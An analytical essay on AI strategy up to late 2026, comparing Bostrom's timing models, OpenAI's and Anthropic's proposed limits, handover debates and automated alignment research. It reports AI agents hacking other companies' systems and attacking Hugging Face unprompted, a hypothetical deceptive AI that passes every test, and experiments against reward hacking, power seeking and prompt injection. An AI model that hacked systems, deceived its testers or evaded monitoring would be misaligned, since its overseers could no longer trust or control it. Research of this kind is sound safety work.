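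By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models hacked into other companies' systems during tests, and the heads of both companies, along with those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had called for slower development, according to the Cyprus Mail. Slower development can still lead to superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said that everyone was still trying "to control a superintelligence". Altman seems to have kept his aim of January 2025, but with less hurry. Zuckerberg stayed closer to his old position and argued that each company should set its own pace, since liability for harm already gives it a strong reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, dismissed the idea of a pause.

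### A century of medicine in a decade

The best-known account of the benefits is *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2024). He expects powerful AI to bring a century of scientific and social progress in five to ten years. In biology, his basic prediction is that AI will achieve in that time what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100 years. It could cure most diseases, lengthen lives, treat mental illness and speed up growth in poor countries, though he thinks sharing the gains fairly would take deliberate effort.

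Amodei imagines all this being done by a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. This is more than a human-level system, since nobody is that good at most things. But much of the benefit comes from the number and speed of the copies, so it isn't obviously superintelligence.

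Amodei rejects the idea that a sufficiently clever AI would transform the world almost at once. He is open to a thousand years of progress in a decade, but very sceptical that anyone could get a hundred years of progress in a single year. He finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add little because slow experiments and social obstacles hold everything up. He says he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

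He asks about the marginal return to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when the people or machines doing it get smarter and everything else stays the same. He thinks these returns diminish, so although he is the most famous advocate of AI's benefits, he doubts that they keep growing in proportion to its ability. AI will probably help build better AI, but he expects this to matter less than many people imagine.

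### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, now argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a large risk of disaster may be worth taking. He compares building superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, on the grounds that everyone alive will die anyway without it.

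His first model has only two options, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. People of that age have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, which works out at a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

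(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if those lives were also twice as good.

Bostrom then allows for waiting, during which safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the chance of dying in a year now (1/40), m₁ the chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which the risk of a failed launch falls. His assumptions lead to a simple rule, which is to launch when that risk has dropped to

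(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Another year of research makes the launch safer, but some people die during the year who would otherwise have lived for centuries. The formula gives the risk at which these two effects cancel out. If safety research achieves nothing, k is zero and the formula gives 97% again. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 19%. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%.

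The table gives some of Bostrom's results. Where two figures appear, the second is for someone who values each future year 3% less than the year before it.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now / wait 29 years | Wait 14 / 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months / 2.6 years | Wait 9 / 11 years | Wait 14 / 16 years |
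| 50% | Wait 7 / 8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The discount makes a big difference when safety research is slow, because it reduces the value of distant centuries. With no safety progress at all, it lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%.

Bostrom then assumes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The first assumption shortens the waits, and the second lengthens them again. Under both assumptions, with a 3% discount rate and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best plan is to wait about eight years. Launching then would still carry a 21% chance of killing everyone.

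His more elaborate models separate the time it takes to develop AGI from a pause before its full release. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers have the real system to work on, and calls this a "safety windfall". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%. Research reduces the risk by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the twelve months after that. The best pause is about nine months. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years.

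Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He argues for building superintelligence fairly soon, but his plan includes a pause that Cotra's Magma never makes. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as coming too early and discrediting later pauses, or driving the work into secret military programs.

### Who counts, and how fast they die

The model counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his own earlier work, which found that even very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they make extinction less likely. In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every previous generation should have bet everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another replied that most people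 do put the living first, citing a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows from one moral view, which he would not endorse all things considered.

Summaries of the paper can easily leave out that caution. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, titled his summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

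The first model has a problem even for people who care only about the living. In it, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can be read as the expected share of people killed. Few people would accept the second option, and anyone who rejects it needs some reason to accept the first.

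In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculation hardly includes people's actual preferences. He suspects that most ordinary people would think you were on drugs if you asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life. Bostrom does consider that people care about their families, but he expects these concerns to roughly cancel out, since the young also want their parents to live. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

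The timing results also assume too many deaths in the near term. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means that 2.5% of people die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model assumes.

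The death rate makes a large difference to how long the rule recommends waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a death rate of 2.5% gives a wait of eight months. A death rate of 0.8% gives a wait of around a decade, until the risk is about 6%. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the true wait is a little shorter than that, but still far longer than eight months. None of this changes the 97% figure, which depends only on how long people live on average.

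### How much of this needs superintelligence

Bostrom's first model compares superintelligence with ordinary life. Someone who wants to stop at human level would instead compare superintelligence with a world full of human-level and narrow AI, which would also have better medicine.

Suppose human-level systems would find the same cure for ageing ten years later, with no risk of extinction. About 8% of people alive today would die during those ten years, so superintelligence would be worth its risk only if that risk was below about 8%. With the model's higher death rate, the threshold would be about 22%. If human-level systems would never find the cure, the threshold would again be 97%. The result therefore depends mostly on whether less capable AI could find the cure, and how much later.

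Bostrom accepts that an early breakthrough against ageing could make it sensible to wait much longer, perhaps fifty years, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He doubts that AI just short of AGI would save many lives quickly, because new medicines need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But in his model, death rates fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, even though medicines developed by superintelligence would also need trials.

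Most of the familiar benefits do not need superintelligence in Amodei's account. The AI geniuses he describes are about as good as the best people in each field, and they cure most diseases through their numbers, speed and breadth. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold can do some of this work. A developer that stopped at that level of ability would keep much of what Amodei promises. But with millions of copies at work, it would still face the danger that Cotra described.

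The best reply is that some problems can't be solved by adding more workers of the same ability. Amodei observes that a tiny group of researchers makes most of the great discoveries in biology, and that the same people often make several. This suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of attempts. Lockwood, who annotated Amodei's essay online, found this argument "powerfully compelling". If the best biologists achieve so much more than good ones, an AI better than the best might achieve even more. A thousand ordinary Go players could have copied one another for years without finding the moves that AlphaGo Zero found in days. Very capable AI might also predict how a drug behaves in the body well enough to shorten clinical trials.

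This is plausible for ageing, which involves many processes at once and which good scientists have long failed to solve. But the record of human discovery covers only the range of human ability, so it can't show how far the pattern continues above that range. Amodei looked at the same record and still expected diminishing returns. The case that superintelligence would do great good is therefore much stronger than the case that people need it for most of that good.

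### Learning by building

Altman wrote in *Reflections* that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually, so that society can adapt and developers can learn from experience. Bostrom's windfall is a version of the same idea, since researchers can learn things from a real system that they could not learn from theory. The hacking incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic learned a good deal from them and nobody could have studied them before the models existed.

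Gradual release, though, is a reason to take a step, find out what happened and fix any problems before the next one, not to go as far as possible. It also works only when people notice mistakes and survive them. The Cyprus Mail reports that in most of the hacking cases the companies found out months later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of Astra that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do. Joe Benton, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that at the present pace people would not see problems fast enough to fix them.

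A system that understands people are testing it poses a further difficulty. Amodei said in a podcast that everyone in Washington would know if a country of geniuses existed. Häggström criticises this claim because a misaligned AI might hide both its aims and its intelligence. Bostrom's model of safety testing does not allow for such deception. It assumes that a system with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time, so a run of passes is a good reason to launch early. Cotra's Alex would pass every test, so people following Bostrom's policy would release it sooner than a less dangerous system that sometimes failed.

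## The view that AI may pass human level within limits that rise

Bostrom's plan has one pause, shortly before the full release of superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic now propose restraints throughout AI's development. On 30 November 2026, each published a plan in which AI would still go beyond human ability. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI gets ahead of people and to raise that limit over time. At Anthropic, Amodei wants to limit how quickly each new model can help build the next.

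### OpenAI's limit on how smart AI gets

OpenAI's statement *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues that people should keep building smarter AI because AI is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments for diseases. It then proposes two principles for standards that all developers would share.

The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could change as developers grow more confident in their safety, security and alignment techniques, and as human capabilities grow. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would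 mostly have to show monitorability, meaning that people or other systems can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. OpenAI chose this test because models have become harder to monitor as their capabilities have grown.

Cotra's argument for stopping depends on misalignment, with Alex seizing control because its aims differ from Magma's. OpenAI argues for a limit even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

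Suppose a government asks a perfectly aligned system to redesign its tax laws. The system proposes ten thousand interdependent changes, all of them right. Ministers can accept or reject the package, but they can't tell a good change from a bad one. The last five packages worked very well, so they accept this one too, and they have stopped deciding anything even though nobody has seized power.

A perfectly aligned system would do what people want, and people want to stay in charge, so it might explain the options and leave the choice to them. Even then, it would have to decide which of a million considerations to mention and how to simplify them, and the ministers' choice would depend on those decisions. The ministers would also need to know the system was perfectly aligned, but in tests it would look just like Alex. OpenAI doesn't take the argument this far, and writes only that such a system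 *may* be beyond control.

Sutskever, of Safe Superintelligence, had suggested such a limit a year earlier. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that capping the power of the most powerful superintelligence would help a lot, but that he was not sure how to do it.

OpenAI doesn't explain how to impose one either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about both companies, points out that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. It also believes society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it names no legislature, agency or treaty that would make the decision or stop a company that ignored it.

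This view also leaves open whether "relative to people" means relative to the best scientists, average adults, or adults with AI tools. If the tools count, every improvement in AI makes people more capable and so raises AI's own limit. And, as with a stop at human level, limiting how smart each system is does not limit how many copies a company runs.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei first called for slower progress in September. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same aims and more ability could take over a large share of the internet's computers.

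He had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He wrote that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, and they spent that time on alignment.

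His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

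In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats that a pause in training is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The blogger thezvi asks which of the three grounds matters most. If the main problem is that rivals would continue, thezvi argues, Amodei should support a pause that includes all of them. If Amodei would oppose even that, he needs a much better argument that AI can be made safe, because the essay asserts this without explaining why.

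### Five principles for a law

The second essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises all five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
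2. Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, test the models and audit the companies. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
3. Companies give independent evaluators access close to an employee's.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency can extend the wait.
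5. The government can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of ability without safety and security to match.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the rules. Anthropic had recently been pitching something weaker. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to stop a model, and only if the model threatened, in the near future, to cause over $1 billion in losses or leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but an Anthropic policy lead said within days that the company would change that part.

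### How a waiting period works

The fourth principle is the most original. Amodei says that recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. At one extreme, companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on chips, which is fairly harmless. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no person understands or intervenes in any of it. AI cannot do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon. He draws a line between the extremes with a waiting period, which gives human researchers time to study a model before it starts work on another.

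The waiting period limits the number of steps in a year. If every model must wait 60 days before it helps with the next, a chain of models can have at most six steps a year, however fast each one works. A 90-day wait allows four steps, and a 14-day wait allows 26. The rule doesn't limit the size of each step, so a company that made an enormous improvement would wait no longer than one that made a modest improvement, unless the agency stepped in.

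The company's staff also continue their research during the wait, using the previous model, so a 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days at first. The effect builds up with each new model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the delays with a model that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project built. His median results are below, and he stresses how uncertain they are.

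| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates probably overstate the delay from the longer wait. Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model, but Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could then try to avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps. Even on Lifland's assumption, the delay would be a few months, whereas Amodei argued in September for a year or two. His proposal would produce a delay that long only if the agency extended the wait considerably or blocked some models outright.

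### What the companies have already held back

After Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. During the wait, it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally. The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that Amodei describes the rule as an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

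The company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. It now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access.

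Lifland thinks the delay matters less than the 14-day rule, though it sounds more dramatic. In his model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use their results. The delay also happens only once, while a waiting period applies to each new model.

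Other restraints affected existing models. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic has since postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. OpenAI, besides its pause in August, stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. In its November statement, it says this came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

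### A cap on level and a limit on speed

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* describes Amodei's proposal as more detailed than those of OpenAI and other large companies. The table shows where the two plans differ.

| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | How smart AI becomes relative to people | How soon a new model may help improve later ones |
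| Figures | None | 60–90 days by law, 14 days at Anthropic |
| How the limit changes | It loosens as confidence in safety and human ability grow | An agency can lengthen the wait |
| Thresholds | Developers show safeguards before passing each one | Government can block a model without matching safeguards |
| Who enforces | Nobody named | A government agency, with evaluators inside the companies |
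| Highest level allowed | Some limit at any given time | None, if safeguards keep up |
| When to give up | If building superintelligence meant losing human control | If Anthropic stopped believing it could build AI safely |

The plans are closest on thresholds, where both companies would make further progress depend on safeguards. Their main limits are also similar in that both restrict the speed of progress. Once AI reaches OpenAI's cap, it can advance only as fast as the cap rises. But OpenAI's cap would rise when safety improves, while Amodei's wait ends on a date. A date is much easier to check, although 90 days could pass without anyone learning anything.

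Amodei's and OpenAI's positions would differ more if alignment research succeeded. Amodei wants time to make AI safe and to let the public debate how to use it, so he would have little reason to go slowly once there had been enough progress on both. OpenAI's reason would remain, because it applies even to perfectly aligned systems. If OpenAI means what it says, it has the stronger objection to AI vastly more capable than people, though Amodei has the more practical plan for the next few years.

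### The AI Futures Project's slower route

The AI Futures Project published a third version in July 2026. Its plan also leads to superintelligence, but slowly, under an international agreement that countries can verify. Lifland calls this Plan A. It would follow an immediate pause in AI research and development, which would provide time and show China that the United States was serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach a deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing the race and looking for ways to slow China down.

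Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about international agreement in the second essay. Lifland doubts that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress, and since America's lead over China is much shorter, slowing down alone would use up the lead before the work was done. If Lifland is right about the time required, Amodei's objection that authoritarian states might get there first becomes an argument for a treaty.

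### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original date in November and will not see the training begin. In the 14-day trial, safety research is allowed and research that makes models more capable is forbidden, but Anthropic itself decides which is which. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay. Its shares began trading eleven days before the second essay, and the blogger suspects that the warnings help to sell the company, though he admits he cannot prove it.

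There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in the document it had to file before selling shares, that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect the model from theft. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But this doesn't show whether the company will keep to its 14 days.

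Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators. In the September essay, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes in part, he wrote that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Evaluators with enough access could look up when a training run started and which projects used a new model. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic were an early example, but because of the company's redactions, the public still has to take a good deal on trust. According to thezvi, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

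Checking is also of limited use without penalties. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish the bank. He also notes that Amodei's worries were not enough to make him delay the sale of shares. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution, which is why he wants a law. But a law needs a willing government, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal.

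### Whether a moving limit would ever bind

A limit does not constrain AI if it rises whenever AI approaches it. OpenAI's limit would rise as confidence in safety grows, and much of the evidence for that confidence comes from the companies that want to continue. Those companies are also under pressure to find the evidence convincing, and OpenAI's safety framework already allows it to relax its requirements in response to a competitor. Anthropic's delay has the same weakness, since Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to begin.

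One reply is that a fixed limit would also be wrong, because nobody knows today what level of AI people will be able to supervise in ten years. A permanent cap would either be too low, and give up benefits for no reason, or be too high. The pauses of 2026 also show that a limit can hold for a while, though each company chose when to end its own pause.

Whether a limit holds depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's second principle, the developer must show that its safeguards are sufficient and may not proceed if there is doubt. This rule is strict, but nobody is assigned to apply it. Amodei proposes an agency that could block a model, but seems to leave it to the agency to act, which favours the company in doubtful cases. A limit would be much more likely to hold if Amodei's agency applied OpenAI's burden of proof than under either proposal alone.

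Even then, someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient. Lifland thinks the science of assessing risk is too weak for this, and that officials and companies will inevitably quarrel over it. He still supports the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement of their own work even less. But he would rather cap the computing power companies may use for AI research and development. Officials can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is safe.

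### Whether superintelligence means handing over control

The most radical objection is that such limits only postpone the moment when people give up control. Critics call the intention to let AI systems take charge "handoverism". In November 2026 Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were pushing back against the view, which it described as common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics saw this as a slippery slope towards giving up free will. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi interprets the complaint largely as a talking point that OpenAI had often spread.

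Amodei denied holding any such view. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea" and that his essays had consistently called for democratic control. He argued that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. In his view, people should not give up self-government for efficiency even if those supporters were right, and the same answer applies word for word to government by AI.

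He distinguished this from letting AI carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he often favours. But he saw reasons to limit that too. AI that builds its own successors may improve faster than people can control, and Anthropic had said in early November that it did not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human supervision. He also warned that researchers who use AI for alignment work may not be able to trust the results.

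thezvi checked the denial against Amodei's public record and found it consistent. The nearest thing to a counterexample was a slide in a company presentation from 2023, which Amodei had not delivered. The accusation that he *wants* a handover therefore looks unfair. But thezvi's own argument does not depend on what Amodei wants. He thinks that once superintelligent systems exist, every arrangement that keeps people in charge is either unstable or worse than a handover. The only plan he knows of without this problem is not to build them.

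The instability comes from competition. Suppose two companies have the same AI, and one lets it make decisions while the other has managers review each one. If the AI is much better than the managers, the first company wins, and the second drops its reviews or goes out of business. Armies and governments would face the same choice. An OpenAI employee known as roon similarly observed during the dispute that an organisation ends up devoting more of itself to bringing AI about faster, whatever its original goal.

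Amodei's comparison with autocracy doesn't answer this. It gives people a good reason to refuse a handover, but a country that refused would still have to compete with countries that accepted. Democracies have survived alongside autocracies partly because autocrats don't make much better decisions, but superintelligence would.

Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher, has a more practical proposal, which is to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems so that people stay in control and aligned systems stay ahead of misaligned ones. He accepts that this fails at the present pace of progress, and by thezvi's account he needs a cap on that pace that he does not know how to set. Apollo Research, which also warned about a gradual handoff, wants companies to tell the government how much of their AI development they have automated, so that officials can at least see it happening.

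A limit on AI's lead over people addresses this problem more directly than a waiting period does. If AI is only a little better than the managers, a company that reviews the AI's decisions loses a little speed, catches some mistakes, and may well survive. As the gap widens, each review slows the company more and catches less. But the limit has to apply to every serious competitor, and it has to cover the number of copies as well as the ability of each, because a manager who can check one system's work still cannot keep up with a million copies.

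## The view that development should stop near human level and use those systems first

OpenAI's rising cap and Amodei's waiting period would both let AI keep improving while people learn to make it safe. An older idea is to stop for a while and have AI do much of that work. Developers would train systems about as able as good human researchers, then stop there and run many copies of them on alignment research. They would train a more capable system only when this research had shown how to make it safe.

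The halt could be temporary. Many of its supporters expect people to build superintelligence eventually, but they doubt that human researchers can work out how to do it safely in the time available.

### Superalignment

This view grew out of an OpenAI plan that did not call for stopping development. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to align superintelligence within four years. OpenAI's existing methods relied on people to judge what a model did, and the company expected this to fail once models were much smarter than the people judging them. The team therefore aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it with vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

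People would still have to align the automated researcher. The team planned to use AI to help people grade work that was too hard for them to judge alone, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of problems inside the model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

Leike gave a deadline of mid-2027 in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He wanted automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", a remark quoted in *Could we automate AI alignment research?* Even one thousand years of work a week would take about 52,000 researchers working at human speed.

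Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote at the time that his team had struggled to get computing power. He moved to Anthropic, which has since done much of the work on automated alignment research.

OpenAI had never said that it would stop training stronger models while the automated researchers worked. A company can give a fifth of its computing power to alignment and use the rest to train stronger models, but then the automated researchers have to align a system that keeps getting more capable.

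### The sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, has made the most detailed argument about when to stop. In *AI for AI safety*, he describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps people build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next system safe, measure its risks, and restrain its development if necessary. If AI speeds up only the first loop and alignment is hard, he expects disaster unless people greatly restrain AI development.

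Carlsmith looks for a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to improve safety work radically but has no way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. Stopping there would give a large AI workforce time to do safety work alongside human researchers, while stopping earlier would mostly give time to the humans. Beyond the sweet spot, AI could overpower people, and they would have to rely on it choosing not to. So if people can stop AI development for only a year or two, he thinks the sweet spot may be the best place to do it.

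He doesn't consider this argument conclusive. Stopping earlier could give people practice and make it easier to stop again later. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races to the brink of destruction and promises to stop at the last moment.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that the first goal should be AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Following Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same research. So if people can safely reach superintelligence on their own, they can also build the MVP and get its help with the rest. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't safely reach superintelligence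 without it.

The argument shows that the route through human-level AI is at least as promising as the direct one, but not that either will work. Carlsmith accepts that research at the level of the best people might not be enough, however much of it is done. In that case, he thinks people should either not build superintelligence or find ways to enhance human intelligence first.

### How long the halt would last

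Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much political support they need and how much time they give researchers. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company that is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead to work on alignment. The company would have to hand the research over to AI quickly, even if the arrangement was "janky". In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge is interested in misalignment risk, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

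Greenblatt later wrote the AI Futures Project's Plan A with five others (Tremlett, 2026, *AI 2040*). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*). During the delay, developers first train AI that matches the top human experts and is honest and cooperative, though it is not guaranteed to stay so in every situation. They then deploy vast numbers of copies to do alignment research and use the results to build systems that people can understand better or even prove safe.

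If this fails, the pause can go on indefinitely, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The same article quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the six, who thinks alignment is probably solvable but doesn't expect people to solve it in time. He recommends the plan but doesn't expect the world to follow it.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, prefers a series of checks to one long pause. After the first halt, developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of ability. He also calculates that a further year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. This holds even if superintelligence would end both death, which takes about 0.75% of people each year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which he puts at 0.1%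 a year.

Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He arrives at a longer delay than Bostrom does in most of his cases, largely because he also counts future generations. But he agrees with Bostrom that the value of a halt depends on how fast the risk falls, so a halt without research progress would only cause delay.

### The August 2026 experiment

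Experiments can now partly answer whether AI can do useful alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described AI agents that outperformed people on one problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, they asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models that anyone can download.

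| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | A user who keeps insisting on a false premise |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | An unfamiliar type of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it reads | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | A new set of games |
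| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | A new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | Cases under European privacy law |
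| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents surveyed earlier research, and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once a monitoring program had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score, and tried again. Agents could build on one another's results but could not use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

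The score was based on three to five tests. For each, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

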